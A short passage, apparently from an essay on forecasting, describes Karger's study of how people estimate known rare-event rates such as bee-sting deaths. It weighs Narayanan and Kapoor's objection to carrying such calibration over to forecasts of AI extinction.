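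Karger prefers to study how people estimate the probabilities of rare events whose rates we know, such as deaths from bee stings or lightning. We can compare each estimate with the known rate, so a single question can expose a ten-thousandfold error. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that track records can't reveal errors about rare events doesn't apply here, because it assumes that we see only whether each event happened. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some question formats give more accurate answers than others. Applying the best format to AI would still require inferring that what works for bee stings works for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to that inference, just as they object to trusting an election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year.
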